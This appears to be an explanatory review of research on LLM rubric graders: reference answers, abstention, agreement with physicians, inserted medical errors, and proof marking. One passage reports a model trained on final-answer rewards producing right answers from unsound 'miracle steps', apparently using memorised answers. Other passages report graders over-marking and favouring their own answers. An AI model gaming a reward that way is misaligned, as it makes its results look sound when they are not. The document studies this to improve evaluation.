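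*Rubricon* tries to find likely errors in advance. A model writes deliberately weak answers that might still pass the current rubric. A reviewer model, which sees only the task and one of these answers, looks for defects, and another model call turns the defects that the rubric misses into new criteria. This should catch common mistakes, but it can't catch a mistake that appears in none of the weak answers.

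### Can a grader recognise an answer it could not give?

When the criterion does not contain the right answer, the grader's own knowledge matters. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much it matters by having the same models answer questions and grade answers.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers that include the full reasoning. The researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench after correcting their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators judged each of the 1,200 answers. An answer with any wrong part counted as wrong. The researchers left out the roughly 14% of answers that got no clear verdict.

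Five of the six models then graded the answers as correct or incorrect, with and without the expert reference. The measure of agreement with the annotators was Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The table separates questions each grader had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly.

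| Grader | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered incorrectly, no reference | Answered incorrectly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no grader did much better than chance on questions it had answered incorrectly. The last two columns compare GPT-4o's grading of the same answers to these questions with and without the expert reference, which raised its score from 0.16 to 0.81. GPT-4o could therefore follow the answers well enough and had mainly lacked the solution, which is evidence against these questions being harder to grade whatever the grader knows. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the reference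 added only 0.13.

Comparisons between the two groups of questions are less reliable. GPT-4o with a reference, oddly, seems to grade better on the questions it got wrong. This may be because κ also depends on the share of answers that are correct, which probably differs between the groups. The estimates for GPT-4o on questions it got wrong also have a margin of error of about ±0.14.

All five graders date from 2024. Current models could answer many more of these questions, so they should grade badly on fewer of them. Using a newer grader helps less when the policy is about as capable as the grader, because the policy will then tend to make mistakes on questions the grader can't answer either.

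Recognising an error can take less knowledge than producing the right answer. A grader that could not state the correct dose of adrenaline might still reject 5 mg as far too much, but it could wrongly accept a familiar figure like 300 micrograms.

Having the grader solve the problem first helps only if it gets the solution right. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) used the grader's own answer as the reference. Models are usually better at confirming correct answers than at catching incorrect ones, and this method helped them catch many more errors on questions they had answered correctly. But on questions they had answered incorrectly, they penalised correct answers for differing from their own. Krumdick and colleagues found the same risk when graders had to choose which of two answers was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered its κ from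 0.30 to 0.16.

### Wrong reference answers

An incorrect reference is worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues compared five conditions on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and calculated κ across all five graders. With expert references, κ was 0.69, and with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were correct, it was 0.61. The margins of these two results overlap, so it probably matters little who writes a reference as long as it is right. With no reference, κ was 0.46, and with a reference from an unrelated question it was 0.50. When people had edited the expert reference to contain a mistake, κ fell to 0.21, mainly because graders rejected correct answers that disagreed with the edited reference.

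A criterion that states the fact resembles a reference answer for a single point, so a wrong criterion should have effects similar to those of a wrong reference answer. However, these graders judged whole answers without a rubric.

Krumdick and colleagues found that graders sometimes identified a reference as wrong and correctly passed the answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often graders rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference. The study used short factual questions from four datasets and replaced the right answer in each reference with a wrong one. Graders were instructed to judge by the reference, so they should have accepted the answer that matched the false reference and rejected the true one.

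GPT-4o often didn't follow the reference it was given. On science questions, its accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. A grader that rejected everything would score 50% in this test, because half of the answers matched the reference they were paired with. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2%, which is only possible if it also accepted true answers that contradicted the reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped-in reference matched the grader's own wrong answer, so graders can follow a false reference if it agrees with the answer they would give themselves.

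Prompting helped only partly. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. When the wrong references were plausible rather than random, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop. The newer GPT-5 followed the false references almost perfectly and lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

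Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the criterion is correct. If a guideline committee changes a dose after the grader's training has ended, a grader that follows the rubric will accept the new dose, while one that relies on its training will reject it. But if a typo in the rubric turns the dose into an overdose, the grader that follows the rubric will credit the overdose. Neither grader can tell from the criterion alone whether the dose was updated or mistyped. The rubric's accuracy therefore matters more with graders like GPT-5, which are less likely to override a mistake in it.

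Newer models, however, do not always follow the reference answer. In *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) observed that some new graders have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they describe as both a benefit and a problem. The difference may be due to the instructions, since a grader told to judge agreement with a reference has less room to depart from it than one told to judge correctness.

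### Graders that could decline to answer

Most rubric graders have to return "met" or "not met", so unlike a physician, they can't report that they can't determine whether a claim is true. Philipp and colleagues gave their graders a third option.

The MedQADE benchmark contains 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, each with one missing term to fill in. Five models answered every question, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine language models marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the medical expertise to judge with confidence. The marking rules resemble a check for correct fulfilment. "Gland in the abdomen" counts as incorrect when the missing term is "pancreas" because it is too vague, and plausible but false answers also count as incorrect.

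The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, from a median rate of 2.7% on the easiest quarter of the difficulty scale to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts.

This was not because Gemini 3 Flash was always right. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, it differed from their majority verdict on 12.2% of answers. A single physician differed from the majority of the other nine on 11.7% on average, so the model was about as accurate as one physician. But the physicians had left out some answers they were unsure about, while the model gave a definite verdict on every answer.

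The comparison has limits. Most of the physicians work in neurology departments and had good reason to skip questions from other specialties. Both groups were also given the flashcard's answer as guidance, though the models were instructed not to use it as a grading key. That answer could have settled many doubts for the physicians as well as the models. The models also ran at their lowest available reasoning settings.

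Abstaining is useful only when the grader would otherwise have misjudged the answer. The two smallest graders abstained most, on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, and they also agreed least with the physicians. One of them, Qwen3-4B, abstained less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether the models would have misjudged the answers they abstained on.

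### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

If a grader doesn't admit uncertainty, developers might look for it by asking the same question several times. But a grader that keeps making the same mistake, as GPT-OSS-120B did on some coding criteria, looks just as certain as one that is right. If a grader gives the right verdict with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

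Agreement of 97.2% fits either a grader that is right 98.6% of the time or one that is right 1.4% of the time, because swapping p and 1 − p gives the same result.

The figure comes from *Rubricon*, which used GPT-5 mini as its grader. Over eight runs, the model's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with a κ of 0.943 between pairs of runs. *Rubricon* also compared the model's verdicts with those of experts on more than 3,400 answer-criterion pairs from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics, and found a κ of only 0.581. Larger models did no better, with 0.560 for GPT-5.2, 0.556 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.580 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

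Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the grader saw only the answer and one criterion, without the task. The experts may also have made mistakes. But when people without the relevant expertise relabelled 367 criteria, they agreed with the experts on 64.0% (κ = 0.281), while GPT-5 mini agreed on 72.5% (κ = 0.455). Many of these criteria therefore seem to require professional knowledge, some of which the model very consistently lacked.

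Agreement between different graders can mislead in the same way. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the annotation guidelines of three benchmarks to make them clearer, without access to the human labels. Five graders then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people didn't increase. Clearer wording can lead graders to read a criterion the same way, but it doesn't tell them whether the answer is true unless it includes the missing fact.

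## How well do graders check medical criteria?

Agreement with human experts is a better test of a grader than agreement with other graders, and medicine has the most data on agreement with experts. On average, graders agree with physicians about as much as physicians agree with each other. The results are much worse when researchers insert a known medical error into an answer and check whether the score falls, partly because many rubrics have no criterion that the error would violate.

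### HealthBench's check against physicians

HealthBench compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the 60,896 judgements made by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. Usually two physicians judged the same case. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 in the original comparison. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

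This is a good result for the grader, but it covers only 34 criteria. These are HealthBench's consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, whereas most of its rubrics also have criteria written for a single conversation. The consensus criteria concern general conduct, such as asking for missing context, referring emergencies and expressing uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the 74 requirements in these criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. By majority vote, the models classed 70.3% as normative, meaning they concern what a good answer ought to do. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. Still, a grader could probably do well in this check without often needing to know whether a dose is right.

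Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Physicians therefore seem to have disagreed more about how to interpret unclear cases than about medicine, although missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

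### What macro-F1 measures

Macro-F1 is the usual measure in these comparisons. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which starts with a separate F1 score for each verdict c ("met" or "not met"):

F1_c = 2TP_c / (2TP_c + FP_c + FN_c)

For "met", true positives (TP) are the criteria that both the grader and the physician mark as met, false positives (FP) are those that only the grader marks as met, and false negatives (FN) are those that only the physician marks as met. The counts for "not met" are defined the same way. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

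The reason for averaging is that one verdict is often much more common than the other. In the HealthBench data, 77% of the physicians' judgements were "met", so a grader that marked every criterion "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. The table shows this grader and two other hypothetical ones on 100 criteria, of which 77 are fulfilled.

| Grader | Fulfilled criteria accepted (of 77) | Unfulfilled criteria accepted (of 23) | Agreement | F1 "met" | F1 "not met" | Macro-F1 |
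|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 77 | 23 | 77% | 0.870 | 0 | 0.435 |
| Lenient | 70 | 12 | 81% | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.709 |
| Strict | 59 | 6 | 76% | 0.831 | 0.586 | 0.709 |

Macro-F1 identifies the grader that accepts everything, but it does not distinguish the lenient grader from the strict one. Both have the same score as GPT-4.1 in HealthBench's check, yet the lenient grader credits more than half of the unfulfilled criteria and the strict one about a quarter. Measuring how often a grader accepts a mention as fulfilment requires counting its false positives.

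### Newer graders

Later comparisons produced higher scores, though on different criteria and answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with experts on about 3,200 medical labels. On a scale of 0 to 100, the three models in the reference panel had macro-F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak training grader, had 76.3. The grader in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, scored 0.808 to 0.844 when compared with physicians.

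The most recent check, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medical practice. Two physicians independently graded an answer to each consultation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements, giving 997 final verdicts. Nine grader configurations scored a balanced F1 between 0.795 and 0.851 against these verdicts, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

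This doesn't mean that the graders are better than physicians, because the final verdicts leave out much of the inconsistency in individual judgements and are therefore easier to match than another physician's first opinion. The physicians had also revised the criteria while they graded. The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, its score fell to between 0.820 and 0.825. GPT-6.1-Sol came last as a grader, although it was much better at answering the medical questions.

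A grader's ratings can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than graders from other model families did.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a grader gives 1,000 verdicts on criteria, 770 of which are fulfilled, and it wrongly rejects 50 and wrongly accepts 50. Its macro-F1 is 0.859. If it also accepts 20 wrong doses that it had rejected before, its macro-F1 falls only to 0.825, even if those 20 were the only criteria in the set that tested a dose.

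In the experts' check, GPT-4o-mini scored a few points of macro-F1 below the panel models. In another test by Mahmoud and colleagues, on medical answers from a small model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5, judged against the panel's majority vote. This suggests that a grader with a macro-F1 a few points lower can produce more than twice as many false positives.

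*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) shows more clearly that a grader can have a high average detection rate and still miss every instance of one fault. The researchers inserted faults into records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults, while a majority of language-model judges detected 87%. But the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The same fault also occurred in unmodified runs. Among 587 that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the result that would justify this. The grader did not check whether the agent had taken that step.

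Comparing graders with physicians also assumes that the criterion is correct, and some medical criteria are wrong. When Hisada and colleagues translated HealthBench into Japanese without adapting it, a rubric about chest pain still required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that criterion, but 48 did once it asked for Japan's number (119) instead. Adapting the whole rubric raised the score of one unchanged answer by Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.51 to 0.84.

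More than a third of the problems that the Japanese team corrected during quality control were already in the original rubrics, so the change of country did not cause them. One criterion deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication.

How a criterion groups its requirements also affects the score. Dixit (2026, *Are We Grading Properly?*) split criteria of the form "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" into separate, equally weighted criteria and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations changed by up to 15.9 percentage points. The "all of" form had lowered scores, and the "at least one" form had inflated them because one item was enough for full credit.

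### Reversed, shortened and padded answers

One way to test a rubric and its grader together is to damage an answer on purpose. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) did this in *RubricRobustness* with HealthBench and with WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They damaged answers in three ways: reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, and adding irrelevant text. They then measured how quickly the score fell as they damaged more of the answer.

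Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text lowered them much less, and often more than 35% of sentences had to be affected before the score fell by 25%. The graders therefore don't just look for keywords, since a sentence usually keeps most of its words when its meaning is reversed.

The slopes also suggest that a single false sentence lowers a score only slightly. If they give the change in score divided by the share of sentences reversed, reversing one sentence in 20 lowers a HealthBench score by about 0.02. Such a small penalty may be fair for a minor point, but in an emergency the reversed sentence could be the instruction to inject adrenaline.

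Reversed statements are also an easy kind of falsehood to detect. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend injecting adrenaline and the answer says "Do not inject adrenaline", the grader can see the failure by comparing the two texts. It can't detect a wrong dose this way unless the criterion gives the right one. The *RubricRobustness* results are good evidence that graders notice what an answer asserts, but weaker evidence that they know whether it is true.

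Small graders can fail even the easy test of telling an answer that satisfies a criterion from one that violates it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took one criterion from each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had a model write one answer of each kind. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is older and much smaller than the graders in most benchmarks, changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 usable pairs. When the researchers instead kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

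Some of these failures may be due to Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the paired answers and the reversed criteria. The researchers checked its output, but an answer meant to violate a criterion may still have partly satisfied it. The figures are better treated as a reason for caution about cheap graders than as an error rate for current ones.

### Noticing what is missing

When an answer omits something, there is no false sentence for the grader to find. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training, can tell when a medical answer lacks something a patient needs to know. Each model judged answers on a three-point scale of missing content, on a five-point scale of potential harm, and with a checklist of criteria specific to the question.

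The answers came from MedExpert and HealthBench. In MedExpert, clinicians had recorded the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and rated how harmful each omission was. The HealthBench set had 1,281 conversations. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a grader gives a better score to a randomly chosen complete answer than to a randomly chosen incomplete one, which is 0.5 for a grader that guesses at random.

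Excluding one setting, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and on MedExpert it never exceeded 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the graders would have saved them almost no work.

Adding examples to the prompt made graders flag more answers but did not make them much better at choosing which ones to flag. On HealthBench, examples for the three-point scale raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 score for incomplete answers from 0.54 to 0.67, which would look like an improvement on its own, but the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

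Even when a grader and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, the clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The grader's reason was that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A comparison of verdicts counts this as agreement, but a developer who revised the answer using the grader's reason would leave out the warning about dropped weights.

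Graders also passed many answers that the clinicians considered incomplete. The study calls these false negatives because it treats incompleteness as the positive result. In 49% to 77% of them, depending on the method, the grader's explanation did not mention the omission. When a grader rejected an answer that the clinicians accepted, it was mostly because of gaps that did not matter clinically.

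These results are weaker evidence about rubric grading than they may seem, because the graders mostly worked without criteria written by clinicians. The two scales contain no such criteria, and a model wrote the MedExpert checklist. Only the HealthBench checklist used clinicians' criteria, and there the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly left this setting out, because they had produced the HealthBench labels by having GPT-4.1 grade the answers with the same criteria. The high AUC therefore shows that the graders agreed with GPT-4.1.

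The other HealthBench results depend on GPT-4.1's labels too, so MedExpert is the only direct comparison with clinicians. GPT-5 Mini also sorted the reasons. The study is therefore strong evidence that these models are bad at noticing omissions on their own, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss one if a clinician's criterion specified what to look for.

### False statements in otherwise unchanged answers

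Farrow, Li and colleagues (*When Rubrics Fail*, 2026) come closest to measuring what happens when an answer stays on topic but is medically wrong. They compiled a list of 13 error types from earlier research and had clinicians review it. The list includes wrong doses, wrong thresholds, missed contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment), fabricated evidence and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care.

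The researchers started with answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 HealthBench questions. Two models decided which types of error could occur in each answer. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. After automatic checks, this produced 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers. The grader scored both answers in each pair with the benchmark's own rubric, one criterion at a time. The researchers did the same with LiveMedBench and with HealthBench Professional, which contains questions from clinicians.

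To check whether the errors mattered, 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose, and its score was indistinguishable from that of the original. The summary measure is a paired AUROC, in which W is the share of pairs where the original answer scores higher, T the share of ties and L the share where the altered answer scores higher:

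AUROC = W + T/2

Because the three shares add up to 1, it follows that

W − L = 2 × AUROC − 1

HealthBench had an AUROC of 0.599, which means the original answer outscored the answer with the error only about 20 percentage points more often than the reverse. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench.

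An altered answer can score higher than the original because graders are not perfectly consistent. When Hisada and colleagues regraded the same answers with unchanged criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Such random changes can raise a score as easily as lower it.

On HealthBench, the original answer beat the altered one most of the time for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, but in all 18 reviews of each, the clinicians said that the change could affect diagnosis or management.

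Two answers can tie because the rubric has no criterion about the fact that changed, so that even a perfect grader would score them the same, or because the grader credits the false statement despite a relevant criterion. Farrow and colleagues conclude that the first cause is more important. Regrading with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 still produced ties more often than any other result, as expected if missing criteria caused most of them. The AUROC of 0.599 does not measure the grader's error rate, because it also reflects criteria missing from the rubrics.

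A separate experiment compared generic rubrics with increasingly specific ones, using 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a collection of medical questions. Results depended heavily on which model did the grading when the rubric was generic, but less so when it was specific, because specific criteria supplied facts that a weaker model might not know.

In the most specific rubrics, 79% of the criteria were about particular medical facts. When the researchers removed these criteria, the AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The conditions were unusually favourable because the model that wrote the rubrics had access to the source material behind the correct answers, but graders still missed some of the false answers.

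The errors in both experiments were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect. The original HealthBench answers may also have contained mistakes. But unlike in agreement studies, the researchers knew exactly what should have lowered the score, because they inserted one error at a time.

### Aspirin for a child

One pair the clinicians reviewed concerned a child with an ear infection. The original answer suggested medicine for pain and fever, "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen", which became "like aspirin" in the altered answer. A medical student and a physiotherapist reviewed the pair independently, and both said the change could affect the child's care. The student explained that children under 16 should not take aspirin for pain because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver. The student added that parents could conclude from the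 answer that aspirin was safe for their child.

Whether a grader would catch the error depends on the criterion. If the criterion is "recommends medicine for pain and fever", both answers deserve credit, because aspirin treats pain and fever. A grader who applied this criterion correctly would still miss the error.

A grader checking "recommends a suitable pain reliever for the child" has to know about Reye's syndrome and connect it with the patient's age, but a grader checking "recommends acetaminophen or ibuprofen" only has to compare drug names.

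A criterion that penalises any recommendation of aspirin would also work here, because aspirin's danger to children is well known and easy to anticipate. Farrow and colleagues found that dosage errors are harder to list in advance.

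## How well do graders check mathematical work?

One invalid step can leave a proof's conclusion unsupported, even if the conclusion is true, because each step relies on earlier ones. A medical answer, by comparison, may still be mostly useful with one false sentence. A mathematical solution can name the right lemma (an intermediate result), follow the expected outline and reach the right answer, yet still fail as a proof because of an invalid step.

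### One invalid step

One example is the problem "Find, with proof, every continuous function f that satisfies x·f(x) = x² for every real number x". The only such function is f(x) = x. For any x other than 0, dividing both sides by x gives f(x) = x. At x = 0 the equation reduces to 0 = 0, which is true for any value of f(0). But f(x) approaches 0 as x approaches 0, so f(0) = 0 because f is continuous.

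Now suppose that a model writes this solution:

"Dividing both sides by x gives f(x) = x for every real x. This function is continuous, as required, and it satisfies the equation because x·x = x²."

The answer is right, but the division is not valid at x = 0. Continuity appears in the solution only as a property of the answer, not as a step in finding f(0). That step is needed because a function with f(0) = 5 and f(x) = x everywhere else also satisfies the equation, and only continuity rules it out.

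The same 7-mark scheme could give very different results depending on how the grader applies it. The grader could look for each expected stage of the solution (outline matching) or check whether each step follows from what came before (step checking).

| Criterion | Marks available | Outline matching | Step checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that f(x) = x for every x other than 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses continuity to show that f(0) = 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
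| Checks that f(x) = x meets the conditions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **4** |

A grader that looked only at the final answer would also give full marks.

Real marking schemes include rules meant to prevent this. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a scheme for a polynomial problem that gives 2 of its 7 marks for proving a lemma. A solution with a flawed proof of the lemma can earn at most 5 marks, and merely stating theorems earns nothing. Such a cap stops a solution from earning marks for later steps that rely on a flawed one.

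Outline matching can also be too strict, because a valid proof may take a route that the scheme doesn't describe. The grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) therefore calls the scheme "advisory guidance, not a script". But judging an unfamiliar argument without an outline takes more mathematical ability.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

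Many mathematical models learn from a reward that depends only on the final answer, so the flawed solution above would earn the same reward as a correct one. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a model and whether rubrics help, in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The paper appeared at a conference the following year under the same title, as Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026).

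Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then searched its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks for correct answers with unsound reasoning, and found six types.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, though the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
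| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

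To find out where the right answer comes from in solutions with miracle steps, the researchers had the model give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 most likely candidates. For problems with miracle steps, the correct answer was among the candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types. The model had probably memorised some answers and used them when its reasoning failed, although the evidence is only a correlation. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces this shortcut as much as it reinforces a real derivation.

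The alternative reward was based on rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem, following instructions that targeted the six types. A rubric could require the solver to check restrictions such as x ≠ 0, to prove a rule instead of testing examples, or to show how one step leads to the next. Each rubric also had to accept any valid method. The researchers removed problems for which Gemini's own solution disagreed with the reference answer.

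The instructions banned vague terms such as "rigor" and called for specific actions a grader can observe. In their worked example, the task is to prove that a quadrilateral is a square. Showing that all four sides are equal does not earn full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The rubric states what a complete argument needs, so the grader doesn't have to work it out.

Gemini then scored a varied set of solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict those scores from the problem, the rubric and the solution. This small grader's score, from 0 to 10, served as the training reward.

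The small grader detected unsound solutions better than two alternatives, with an F1 score of 0.693. A model of the same size that had a description of the six types but no rubric scored 0.549, and a model that graded individual steps without criteria for the problem scored 0.381. The model without a rubric was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it was not trained on Gemini's scores.

The researchers trained the same base model with each reward and tested both versions on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The model trained on final answers solved 26.7%, and the model trained on rubrics solved 62.6%. Across the evaluation, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute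 to longer solutions with more room for small slips.

This is good evidence that training with a rubric can make a model reason more soundly if the criteria require valid steps. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the grader, and judged the soundness of the final solutions. A check against human annotators showed that its judgements were accurate (F1 of 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But Mang and colleagues did not test having Gemini score solutions without rubrics, so part of the benefit may come from learning from a stronger model.

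Even the trained grader missed many errors. Of the solutions to which it gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were still unsound.

### Over-marking in 2025

Proof problems often have no final answer to compare, so the score depends on how the grader marks the proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Two experts marked each solution, and the maximum total for the six problems was 42 points. Three models also marked the solutions, using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of marked work.

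The human markers gave o3-mini's solutions an average total of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5. The ratio of 22 to 1 looks extreme partly because the human score was close to zero, but the difference of nearly 19 points is also very large. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

The over-marking also distorted the ranking. o3-mini gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, which the experts had given 1.2. It gave only 18.4 to the May version of DeepSeek-R1, which the experts had ranked first with 12.6. The third grader, o4-mini, was much closer to the experts on most models, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI models and gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the experts had given it 1.2.

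Results later that year looked better, partly because of how the researchers measured them. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models on difficult proof problems correlated at 0.93 with the experts' averages. But a correlation does not detect uniform over-marking, because adding one point to every mark leaves it unchanged. Averaging over 30 problems also hides errors in individual marks.

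The same study introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with expert marks. On this set, the graders judged one solution at a time, without a reference solution or guidelines, and sorted it into one of four categories from "correct" to "incorrect". The best grader, o3, put 54.0% of the solutions in the right category.

Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme each help graders. Their benchmark, ProofBench, contains 435 solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. The table shows how far each grader's average mark was above or below the experts' average.

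| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, every grader gave 0.9 to 2.6 points too many. The marking scheme reduced this error more than the reference solution did. Every grader was more generous with both than with the scheme alone, which helped only o3, the only grader that the scheme alone had left clearly too strict.

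The graders may have improved less at finding errors than the scheme's effect suggests. The experts had marked with the same scheme, so the graders could also see how the experts divided the 7 points. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell.

Over-marking was worst for bad proofs. With neither aid, o3 over-marked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Even the best setup, which combined five runs of o3 with both aids, sometimes rewarded solutions that copied the structure of the marking scheme but made false central claims. It also treated fatal errors, such as an invalid reduction of the problem to a simpler case, as minor gaps in justification. A grader that only matched solutions to an outline would make the same mistakes. But this grader also under-marked about as often, for example by deducting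 points twice for one flaw or demanding a justification for every small step.

### Graders in 2026

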